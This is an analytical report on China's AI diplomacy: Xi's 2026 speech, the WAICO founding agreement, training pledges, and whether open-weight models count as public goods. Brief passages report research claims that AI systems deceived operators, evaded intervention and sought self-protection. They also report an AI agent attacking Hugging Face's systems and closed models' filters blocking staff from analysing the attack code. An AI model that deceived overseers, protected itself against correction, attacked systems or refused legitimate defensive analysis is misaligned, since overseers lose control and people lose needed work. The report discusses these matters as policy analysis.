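China falls furthest short of Kindleberger's leader on cost. That leader bore costs that others would not, whereas a resolution, two plans and a proposal for an organisation are cheap to produce. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes the white paper as a balancing act between global ambitions and financial restraint. Training a frontier model is expensive, but companies pay for it, and they need revenue. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 Shanghai conference that rising costs make it ever more tempting for Chinese firms to stop publishing their models.

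Schaefer also thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. A selfish motive like that would not stop the models from being a public good. The United States built GPS for its own armed forces, but anyone's phone can use the signal. What matters is whether the supplier can later cut people off. China could not take back a model file already on a ministry's computers, but it might withhold the next version.

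### Why AI should be shared, in the Chinese account

The most distinctive Chinese argument is that AI derives from the knowledge of all humanity. In his 2026 speech, Xi called it an asset "that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, had told officials and experts from 20 countries the previous October that AI, as a crystallisation of human wisdom, should not become a privilege of the wealthy or the powerful, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). Neither spelled out the reasoning, which is presumably that people all over the world wrote the texts and did the science from which AI models learn, so all of them have some claim on the result.

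This is an argument about what people deserve, and it holds whether or not AI is non-rival. It is a strong argument, since most of those writers gave no permission and received no payment. But it doesn't settle what they are owed, and a share of the profits might satisfy the claim as well as a free copy of the model would. The argument also applies to much besides AI. A new cancer drug draws on centuries of shared science, yet most countries, including China, let the inventor patent it. And if the argument is valid against American companies, it also applies to Chinese companies that keep their models to themselves.

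China also uses the term to object to monopolies and blockades. Xue and Chen write that only a handful of countries can build large models from the ground up, and that the core research is mostly in China and the United States. They cite the International Monetary Fund's AI preparedness index, in which developed countries scored 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32 in April 2024. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, lists export controls on advanced chips among the causes of new divides. In *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), Xiao argues that AI governance should deliver global public goods rather than contain a rival's technology.

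Chinese texts rarely name the United States in this connection or mention that China is one of the two countries where the technology is concentrated. They also limit the openness they ask for. In the action plan, China called for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" but did not define "sensitive", so each government can presumably decide for itself what counts as sensitive.

The third strand is that every country should choose its own path. In *中国关于全球数字治理有关问题的立场*, a submission to the UN on the planned Global Digital Compact, China asked for respect for each country's choice of how to develop digitally. Under the 2023 initiative, AI suppliers would strictly obey the laws of the countries they sell to. Xi's third observation in 2026 was that AI must not erode the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of national cultures. This position is attractive to governments that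 worry foreign models will bring in foreign politics, and it gives them a good deal of control over what chatbots can tell their citizens.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would keep to the principle when it was inconvenient. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters so that it depends less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. Also, if each government sets its own rules, one with lax rules can expose its neighbours to accidents and misuse. China's answer is a global framework based on consensus, which protects sovereignty but lets any reluctant government delay decisions.

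The last strand treats development as a right. The General Assembly declared a right to development in 1986, with the United States casting the only vote against, and China has long made the idea central to its diplomacy. In 2023 it applied the language of rights to AI, and in 2026 Xi spoke of preventing "new historical injustice". Such a right could mean either that nobody may obstruct a country that is developing AI, or that richer countries must help it do so.

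The 2023 initiative is fairly specific about what counts as obstruction, naming exclusive groups, supply-chain disruption and coercive measures, but much vaguer about assistance. If nobody obstructed a health ministry, it could order the chips to run Kimi K3, but it would still need the money to pay for them.

### Safety, security and control

Xi built his 2026 speech around four "observations", on openness and innovation, on risk, on the diversity of civilisations, and on international cooperation. In the second, he asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI stays a trusted tool that is "always under human control". Near the end, he also called for constantly refined measures "to forestall loss of control". The theme of human control also appears in the 2023 initiative, and Li said in 2025 that AI must remain a tool that humans control.

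In the same remark, Xi said countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. The white paper and the submission on the Global Digital Compact contain similar complaints about trade and technology wars. The obvious target is American control over chip exports.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both the safety of AI systems and the security of states, which an English reader may see as separate topics. The Chinese text of Xi's speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), uses *anquan* early on, when he asks how to keep things secure once algorithms take part in decisions. A Chinese official can therefore demand more *anquan* from AI developers and, in the next sentence, accuse another government of using *anquan* as an excuse.

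Xi did not say how to tell a proper precaution from an overstretched one. His phrase about one country's security suggests that limits would be acceptable if many countries agreed on them but suspect if one country imposed them alone. That standard would count against American chip controls and against any limits China put on foreign access to its own models. The press was already discussing such Chinese limits when Xi spoke.

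Two contributors to the 2026 DigiChina forum disagree somewhat about how much Xi's words reflect a fear of misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, is the more cautious, though the phrase "loss of control" (失控) struck her as new. Xi had used it in January about future technologies in general, but this was his first known use of it for a risk specific to AI. He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might show concern about flaws in the models as well as in how people use them.

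But Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community. "Controllable" has long been used in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to her to treat human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power. If Xi meant control in that sense, a perfectly obedient AI system could still be a problem, because people might come to rely on it too much.

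Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, pays more attention to where Xi placed safety in his speech. Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it only briefly. This time it was the second of four points, and Xi had discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu calls this a subtle but meaningful shift and attributes it to China's progress in AI. While Chinese models lagged, disaster seemed distant and rules for applications seemed sufficient. Now that the models are near the frontier, a country that wants to lead has to show that it takes other people's fears seriously.

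Lu's explanation works whether or not the concern is sincere, and Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Actions would be better evidence of sincerity than the order of topics in a speech. At the time, China emphasized the safety of applications and required rather little of developers of the underlying models. Schaefer expected that to change, with more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

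The article by Xue and Chen, published a month later, comes much closer to expressing the fears Arcesati was looking for. They warn of severe consequences if an AI system's goals depart from human intentions and people fail to step in. They also report that AI systems in experiments have deceived their operators, evaded intervention and tried to protect themselves. Xue and Chen do not speak for Xi, but their article explicitly supported his speech and appeared on the theory page of the party's newspaper, so the subject is evidently acceptable there.

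Xue and Chen write that all countries should treat the security, reliability and control of AI as "vital international public goods", a conclusion Western advocates of AI safety could endorse. Chinese official writing therefore includes both the view that AI is the public good and the view that safety is. Xue and Chen see no conflict between the two. In the same article, they celebrate the release of Kimi K3 as the largest open-source model in the world, but they do not say how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should withhold it.

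## What has China offered other countries, and what has it delivered?

China's most ambitious offer is WAICO. The government proposed it on 26 July 2025, but for almost a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed a founding agreement in Shanghai. China has also promised developing countries training, a weather-warning system, an open model and other help. Most of these offers are recent, so there is more evidence about their terms than about their results.

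### The founding agreement

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purposes are broad enough to cover almost any AI project: to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

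RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) is more specific. The RCC is a group of communications authorities from mostly post-Soviet countries, six of which signed the agreement. The RCC lists three main functions for WAICO: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable (able to work with one another), and supporting open-source AI. It also mentions wider access to AI technologies and services. Standards are WAICO's best claim to supplying a public good, since non-members could use them too.

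Safety gets less attention. The RCC includes "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among WAICO's objectives, but none of the three functions involves testing models, inspecting developers or reporting accidents. In November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the focus would be practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. WAICO could still work on safety through its standards, which could specify how to test models before release. So far, Chinese officials have mostly described a body for spreading AI, although Xi spoke about loss of control the day after the signing.

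The ministry's announcement does not cover WAICO's organs, voting rules or funding, which will largely determine who controls it. With one vote per country, the African and Asian members could outvote China. A consensus rule would let any member block a decision, and votes weighted by contributions would favour whoever pays most. If China covers nearly all the costs, it will act rather like Kindleberger's leading power, which supplies a good while others free-ride. But the secretariat will then find it hard to disagree with the government that funds it.

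WAICO is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, citing the Chinese business publication Caixin. The agreement still commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

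Every UN member already had a seat at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which had met the week before. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026) recounts that the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, had also adopted a declaration rejecting duplication in AI governance and asking for the UN to remain at its centre. BRICS members Brazil, Russia, China, Indonesia and Ethiopia all signed the WAICO agreement. They can reasonably argue that WAICO does not duplicate the UN's work, because the UN's panel and Dialogue produce assessments and discussion, whereas WAICO is supposed to run projects. That argument is weaker for standards and training, because the UN's Advisory Body had proposed a standards exchange and a training network.

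### Who has joined

| Date in 2026 | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 29 countries, among them China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon | 29 |
| 30 July | Dominica | 30 |
| 31 July | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam | 37 |
| By mid-August | One more | 38 |

*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, lists the names for the end of July. On 9 November Guo still gave the total as 38, about a fifth of the UN's 193 members.

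Guo called all 38 countries founding members, as some state media do. In July the ministry had used that term for the 29 countries that signed on the first day. Treaties often count every state that signs before a deadline as a founder, so the two uses may be compatible, but "38 founding members" does not mean that 38 countries signed at the ceremony.

Signing is also only the first step. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo said China was the first member to ratify and presented the vote as a sign of its commitment to setting up the organisation. WAICO was therefore still being set up nearly four months after its founding.

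The first 29 signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, The Next Web reports, citing Reuters. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to the conference, so many governments attended without signing.

Some signatures are also stronger evidence than others of the offer's appeal. American sanctions leave Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran with few other sources of advanced technology. Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam can buy from both American and Chinese companies, so their decision to join is better evidence that governments see WAICO as useful. It is still fairly weak evidence, because signing committed them to little and did not require them to stop working with anyone else.

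### Which pledges are public goods?

Xi's pledge of 5,000 training places over five years is the easiest of China's offers to measure. The others include AI application centres with six regional bodies, a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries, an open model called Fenghe, and an action plan for AI cooperation and development covering eight areas. The offers differ greatly on the two economic tests.

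| Offer | Does one use leave less for others? | Can someone shut others out? | What would count as delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 training places | Yes, each place goes to one person | Yes, the organisers choose who attends | People who finish a course and use it at work |
| Application centres | Yes, for staff time and machines | Yes | Centres that are open, staffed and in use |
| MAZU | Not for the method; yes for installation and support | Yes, unless China publishes the method | Warnings that arrive in time for people to act |
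| Fenghe | Not for the model file; yes for the machines that run it | Hardly, once the weights are public | A file that anyone can download and run |
| Eight-area action plan | Not for the text; projects vary | Not for the text; projects vary | Completed projects |

Fenghe comes closest to a global public good, as other open weights do, and the training places are the furthest from it.

MAZU can be close to a club good among countries and a public good within each of them. When China offers the system to 30 governments, it can still leave out a thirty-first. But once a government installs the system and issues a storm warning, everyone in the area can hear it, and one family's use of the warning doesn't prevent another's. Publishing the method would make it available to every government, although a poor country would still need weather stations, computers and a way to reach people whose phones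 are off.

The training has some of this character too. A course might teach an official to write a sound contract for AI services, and thousands of clinic patients could then benefit without taking the course themselves. A place on the course is still a private good, and much of its value to the public depends on what the trainee does afterwards.

According to the action plan, which Costigan quotes in DigiChina's forum on the conference, China will be "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South". In the strict economic sense, nobody can contribute a global public good to only one part of the world, because a published scientific result is available in Paris as well as in Dar es Salaam. The phrase makes more sense as a statement that the Global South's needs will decide what the scientists work on. That could be valuable, since companies have little reason to build models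 for languages or crops that bring in no revenue.

The table also shows that public goods have a practical advantage, because outsiders can check whether they exist. Anyone can try to download a model, but checking a training programme requires attendance records and, ideally, interviews with participants a year later. The organisers control most of that information.

### How far 5,000 places go

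The 5,000 places average 1,000 a year over five years. If 130 developing countries shared them equally, each would get about eight a year, or 38 over the five years. If China reserved them for the other 37 countries that have signed the WAICO agreement, each would get about 27 a year.

Eight trainees a year would mean much more to Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, than to Indonesia, which has more than 280 million. But eight well-chosen people could matter even in a large country, because a health ministry that wanted to run Kimi K3 on its own machines would need only a small team of capable engineers. If each of the 1,000 trainees taught twenty colleagues at home, the programme would reach another 20,000 people a year, though second-hand teaching is usually less thorough.

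The length of the courses matters at least as much as the number of places. A promise of 1,000 places could be fulfilled with two-week seminars, which would provide 2,000 person-weeks of teaching a year, or with year-long courses, which would provide 52,000. In a two-week seminar, a regulator can learn what questions to ask a supplier, but a civil servant cannot learn to adapt and maintain a large model.

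Yao et al., a team at Fudan University, are broadly favourable to China's policy, but they write that effective cooperation should not stop at buying equipment, gaining access to platforms or attending short-term training. They want "capacity co-building", which includes local computing infrastructure, the ability to govern data, models for languages with little training data, and tools for evaluating safety. By that standard, the 5,000 training places are a start, and their value depends on whether the trainees have machines to work with when they return.

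### From announcement to delivery

WAICO is the clearest case of China following through. In less than sixteen months it went from a proposal with no announced members to a signed agreement that China had ratified, which is quick for an international organisation. But so far China has delivered only the legal foundation of a body that may later provide standards and training.

The 2024 capacity-building plan is older, so it has had more time to produce results. The October 2025 training workshop in Shanghai, where Sun Xiaobo spoke, brought together officials and experts from 20 countries. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia in AI capacity-building, according to The Next Web. That judgment carries some weight because it comes from outside the Chinese government, but it describes China's growing presence more than what anyone learned. Neither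 it nor the workshop's attendance shows whether ministries now use AI better.

There are also institutions for teaching. *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) reports that members of a Global AI Capacity Development Network held a roundtable at the July conference. Like the workshop, the roundtable was a step toward training people and should not be counted as training.

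Commercial activity at the conference was on a much larger scale. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports 20.36 billion yuan in intended purchases. That is about $3 billion, which happens to be Guterres's target for the UN's global AI fund. Like pledges, these purchases may not happen, because buyers can still change their minds. But the figure helps explain why companies and officials came from so many places. The conference is a trade fair as well as a diplomatic event, with 1,117 exhibitors and 177 major procurement delegations.

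China Daily also reports that the telecoms company China Unicom will invest more than 25 billion yuan (about $3.7 billion at the same exchange rate) in computing infrastructure in Shanghai. The training programme is modest compared with what Chinese companies invest at home. Such domestic spending is normal, since every country with the means builds at home first, and it may eventually support services abroad.

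### Aid or recruitment?

Many governments have reason to accept China's help because they need it and few others are offering any. A government that wants its civil servants trained next year has little reason to care whether Washington thinks the offer is sincere. Costigan argues that China's promise to protect developing countries from exclusion probably means more to leaders and citizens in places without leading AI companies, which she notes are most of the world. China's language about equality and cultural diversity is meant for them rather than for American officials, who may dismiss it.

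Costigan says the other purpose is to win friends among non-Western countries. She adds that China's claim to be part of the developing world becomes harder to sustain as its economic power grows. If other countries find that claim less convincing, they will see China less as a fellow member of the Global South and more as a large supplier seeking customers.

Schaefer sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and as a "pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack". A stack is the set of technologies behind an AI service, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. In her account, Xi is betting that an organisation in Shanghai will attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules made by institutions they did not build.

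She thinks this offer is more attractive than most, but that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not been very successful. She wanted a broader range of countries to sign before she would believe that WAICO was gaining real support. Nine more have joined since the first ceremony. Vietnam and Georgia add some breadth, but the members are still overwhelmingly developing and post-Soviet countries, so her doubt is still largely justified.

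These two readings are compatible. A scholarship can educate a student and build goodwill toward the country that paid for it, and governments everywhere give aid partly for that reason. For the recipient, the donor's motive matters less than how much it would cost to change suppliers later. A course on evaluating any AI model leaves a ministry freer to choose among suppliers, while a course on operating one company's platform makes it more dependent on that company, even if both courses train the same number of people.

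Malaysia shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. Yao et al. describe it as the first country in Southeast Asia with a "sovereign full-stack AI ecosystem". A Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs infrastructure built on Chinese AI chips and open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a national laboratory has adapted open models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. This arrangement gives Malaysia control over its data and its copies of the models, but the country will need replacement chips within several years and probably newer models sooner.

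WAICO's work on interoperability could reduce that kind of dependence. If its standards let a ministry replace a Chinese model or chip with an Indian or American one without rebuilding everything else, members could accept Chinese help now and switch suppliers later at a reasonable cost. Standards written around Chinese products would make switching more expensive. Smaller members therefore have a strong interest in how WAICO drafts its standards and whether its voting rules let them object.

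## Do freely downloadable models make AI a public good?

A ministry that downloads a model's weights is less dependent on one supplier, because it can keep using the file whatever the supplier does next. This is a large part of the case for open-source AI, and Xue and Chen count open models among the public goods that China supplies. The file itself comes close to meeting the economic definition of a public good. But most releases leave out the training data, few AI systems meet the UN-backed standard for digital public goods, and a company that releases one version can withhold the next.

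### The case for openness

In the introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian gives three examples of groups that own AI he thinks they could not have rented, and he calls that ownership "the whole idea". A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to fit on the phone. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code.

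Owning a copy of a model matters most when a supplier or its government blocks its use. Mozilla's Mark Surman, writing in Fortune (2026), points to the US government's suspension of access to the American model Mythos, which alarmed governments and companies elsewhere. Nobody could have suspended access to a downloaded copy. Closed models can also block particular requests. After an AI agent attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, its staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests. The staff then did the work on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

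American companies make a more commercial version of the case. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues that open weights increase competition, lower costs and let customers avoid depending on a single provider. Microsoft's version (2026) describes open-weight models as ones anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Chinese developers have similar reasons. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes their open sharing of models and research as a strategy for large-scale deployment.

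The evidence on prices is fairly good. Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's quality became about 60 times cheaper to use in 45 months, though better chips and more efficient designs must account for much of that. *Two Loops* (2026), by Ngor Luong, an analyst for a US congressional commission on China, offers a more direct comparison. It reports that in January 2026 the open model Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, with equal scores on a general index. Open models can also become more expensive, as when DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. But if other companies can host the same weights, customers can look for a cheaper host, which they can't do with a closed model.

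The claim about power is harder to assess. Announcing Mozilla's first edition, Krikorian said the issue was now "who has the power to shape, audit, and improve" models. Thousands of people can adapt an open model, but very few organisations can train a large one from scratch, and everyone else starts from what those few decide to publish.

Meta was the best-known Western advocate of openness in 2024. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter arguing that open source would spread AI's benefits and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. Since then Meta has been less consistent, publishing some models and withholding others. It published two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but withheld the most powerful one, Behemoth, and late that year the press reported that its next flagship would be closed. Luong writes that one reason was concern that Chinese labs had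 used Llama to catch up. Meta then released new open models in the summer of 2026, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

### What a release includes

A typical release contains the weights, some code for running them, a licence and a description of the model. It usually omits the training data and the code used to prepare it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires open-source AI to include an account of its training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases in August 2026, and none met this requirement. The Digital Public Goods Alliance complains that people often misuse the term "open-source AI" for such releases.

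Without the training data, a ministry can only partly inspect a model. It can test how the model answers questions about Taiwan or tuberculosis, and retrain the model if it dislikes the answers, but it cannot check whether the developer used stolen medical records or which documents the developer left out.

Licences also vary. Of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face tracked, 59% used the Apache 2.0 licence and 22% the MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use and alteration. None was limited to non-commercial use, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article on a trade-promotion body's website. Moonshot is stricter with large resellers of Kimi K3. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers agreed to call models with an open-source licence "Open Weights" and those with a proprietary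 licence "Weights Available", according to a forum post by jomaris. K3 seems to belong in the second group.

Releasing a model doesn't commit its developer to updating it either. Users can do some of the maintenance themselves. Hugging Face hosts 28,531 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in a compact format for ordinary computers, and the Qwen team made only 54 of them. But adding a year of new knowledge to a large model costs more than having a volunteer fix a bug in a program.

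The Digital Public Goods Alliance requires much more than weights. *AI systems as digital public goods*, by the alliance's chief technology officer, Ricardo Mirón Torres (2025), lists the requirements as open licences for the data, code and model, and documentation of the model's limits and of how the developer tested for bias, security and misuse. Kimi K3 and Apertus, the Swiss model that Krikorian praises, differ greatly in how well they meet these requirements on the main components.

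| What the standard requires | Kimi K3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on open-source terms | Published, but large resellers need an agreement | Published |
| Code for preparing data and training | Not published | Published |
| Training data under open licences | Not published | Published, but its licences may vary |

Even Apertus might have trouble with the last requirement. Its developers trained it only on publicly available data, according to swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model*. But publicly available material, such as an article on a newspaper's website, can still be under copyright. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* now lists three AI systems among 243 digital public goods, compared with none in Marwala's foreword of June 2026.

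The Alliance knows that its standard excludes useful systems. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, defend it by arguing that without open data, promises to do no harm and to stay independent of any one platform lose much of their meaning. Stinckwich and colleagues would describe openness in degrees and let trustees control access to sensitive data. The Māori speech project supports their view. It serves people whom the market neglects, but it would probably fail the present test because its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. The Alliance is reviewing the rule.

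A table by Schlag (2026), who leads the Apertus project, suggests why fully open models are rare. The developers listed as sharing only weights are companies, including Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. Those that share everything are mostly universities, nonprofits and public consortia. Publishing its data would help a company's competitors and might expose it to copyright suits, which are smaller concerns for a university.

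### Who uses open models?

The most-quoted adoption figures come from Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026). In roughly the first seven months of 2026, Hugging Face's site recorded 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models, 418 million of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's. The Google and Meta figures are company totals, not just downloads of Gemma and Llama.

Alibaba gives a larger figure for Qwen, more than 3 billion downloads. Rai describes this as the total for the past six months, but the China Daily article calls it a cumulative total across all platforms, which would include earlier years. If Rai is right, other sites must have supplied at least a billion of those downloads in half a year.

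Using yet another method, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025. Comparing that total with the 227 million for 2026 does not show that Meta has lost more than half its users. The 2025 figure covers nearly a full year and the 2026 figure about seven months, and Praas and colleagues stopped counting each model a year after its release.

| Who counted | Downloads | Period | What the count covers |
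|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Qwen 2.045 billion; Google 418 million; Meta 227 million | About January to July 2026 | Its own site |
| Alibaba | Qwen, over 3 billion | Six months or cumulative | All platforms, in the China Daily account |
| Praas and colleagues | Qwen2.5, over 750 million; Llama 3.1 and 3.2, over 500 million | 2025 | Each model's first year after release |

The trend is clearer than the totals. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

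Download counts do not show how much good the models do. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that they measure how often a file is retrieved, not how often anyone runs the model or what they earn from it. If a health ministry downloads K3 once and 10,000 nurses use it daily, that counts as one download. A test server that fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, even if it helps nobody.

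Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion for about 1%. People and programs downloaded one small, years-old model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months, equal to three-quarters of the total for the entire Qwen family. It helps search software compare passages of text. The trillion-parameter models that feature in diplomatic speeches are a tiny share of downloads, though many more people use them through hosted access.

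Usage data are mixed. On the marketplace OpenRouter, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But OpenRouter mostly attracts developers who compare models before choosing one. Luong cites a RAND study in which American models received 93% of visits to the websites of leading chatbots in August 2025.

Mozilla also surveyed developers and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with many using both. Projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. The most common complaint was the cost of computing, followed by security and compliance. The published regional breakdown has no column for Africa, and the eight regions it shows account for nearly all of the 1,411 respondents. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the places where the claim to be serving humanity matters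 most.

In a survey by Stinckwich and colleagues, respondents in countries that are less prepared for AI put relatively more weight on free access, local languages and training. The survey had only 37 participants, so the finding is suggestive at best, but it fits what the UN's experts said about infrastructure in 2024.

### Does openness feed Chinese industrial power?

Luong's *Two Loops* is the most developed argument that China gains more from open models than it gives away. In the first loop, which is digital, a Chinese lab publishes a model, developers adapt it, and other labs study and improve on the results. DeepSeek, for instance, trained a version of Qwen to reason like its own R1 model. Each lab saves some of the cost of starting from nothing, and new companies such as Moonshot become known quickly enough to attract staff and investors.

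The second loop takes place in factories. Open models let a manufacturer cheaply build a small, specialised system, such as one that checks parts on a production line. The system generates data about real operations, engineers use the data to improve it, and the improved system can take on more work. In one Guangdong factory, AI trained on camera footage reduced equipment repairs by 20% and saved more than a million yuan a year. Small models connect the two loops because open communities produce them most readily and factories can afford to run them.

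Luong concludes that American chip controls slow the training of frontier models but do little about small models in factories, which need less advanced chips. Data sharing is also uneven, because foreign developers publish their improvements to Chinese models while China's data security law restricts what Chinese companies can send abroad.

The first loop is well documented, but its benefits extend beyond China. According to The AI Wire, most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 build on Chinese ones. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. An American engineer can learn from DeepSeek's published methods as easily as an engineer in Hangzhou can.

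The second loop depends much less on openness toward foreigners. A factory in Vietnam that downloads Qwen sends nothing back to Alibaba unless it chooses to, and the data from Guangdong belong to people there. China would still have its factories if its labs published models only at home. The evidence for this loop is also weaker. Luong quotes a co-founder of Z.ai who calls China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered", and acknowledges that success with open models has not clearly given Chinese companies a larger share of the applications market.

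If Luong is right, a country with many factories gains more from a free model than a country with few. Most public goods benefit some countries more than others. A published weather forecast, for example, is still a public good even though it is worth more to a country with a large fishing fleet.

### Private motives and the next version

Something can be a public good even if its provider has a selfish motive, as with GPS, and that motive can help reduce undersupply. If a free model brings Alibaba enough cloud customers, or Nvidia enough chip orders, that benefit alone may exceed the cost. AMD and Nvidia, which both sell AI chips, published the most new open models in early 2026, over 200 each.

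Motives do affect what users get. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) warns that a company that downloads free weights may still depend on one maker's chips or one provider's cloud, in which case the dependency "has moved rather than disappeared". An article in Tech Policy Press argues that, without considerable public investment, open software and data become free raw material for the largest technology companies.

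Developers' motives also help predict when they will stop releasing open models. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4% of the money, according to Mozilla figures quoted in Tech Policy Press. If those figures are right, closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of work. Users benefit from that difference, but open-model developers have to fund the next training run some other way. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that the long-term future of open models is more a question of economics than of ability. Lambert also expects closed labs to gain from training on user feedback, which developers don't receive from people who run downloaded copies.

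In November 2026 Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed too. Its open models are the most downloaded, but it reserves its best model for paying customers. Moonshot, by contrast, published the weights of its strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same month.

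If a company stops publishing open models, its users can keep the old version, adapt it, or switch to another company's open model. The ability to switch makes the overall supply more reliable than any one company's commitment. But the companies face similar costs and watch one another's revenue, so several could stop publishing at about the same time. Universities and public consortia face less of this pressure, but they usually have much less computing power and depend on public budgets.

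### How far open models trail closed ones

How much such a closure would matter depends partly on how quickly an old model falls behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and no better open model had appeared. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

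By this measure, the gap grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. If every company stopped releasing open models today, the best one available would be more than a year behind by next December.

Other estimates are broadly similar. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025 (*Open-weight models*) and of four months for January to May 2026, a gap it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open model had the hacking and cyber-defence abilities that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

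The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason is that developers can train toward public questions, deliberately or not, which inflates the scores of models whose makers rely on good results to attract attention. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap between the models anyone can download and those the leading companies use themselves is therefore probably longer than 93 days.

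## How do the United States and countries without leading AI companies respond?

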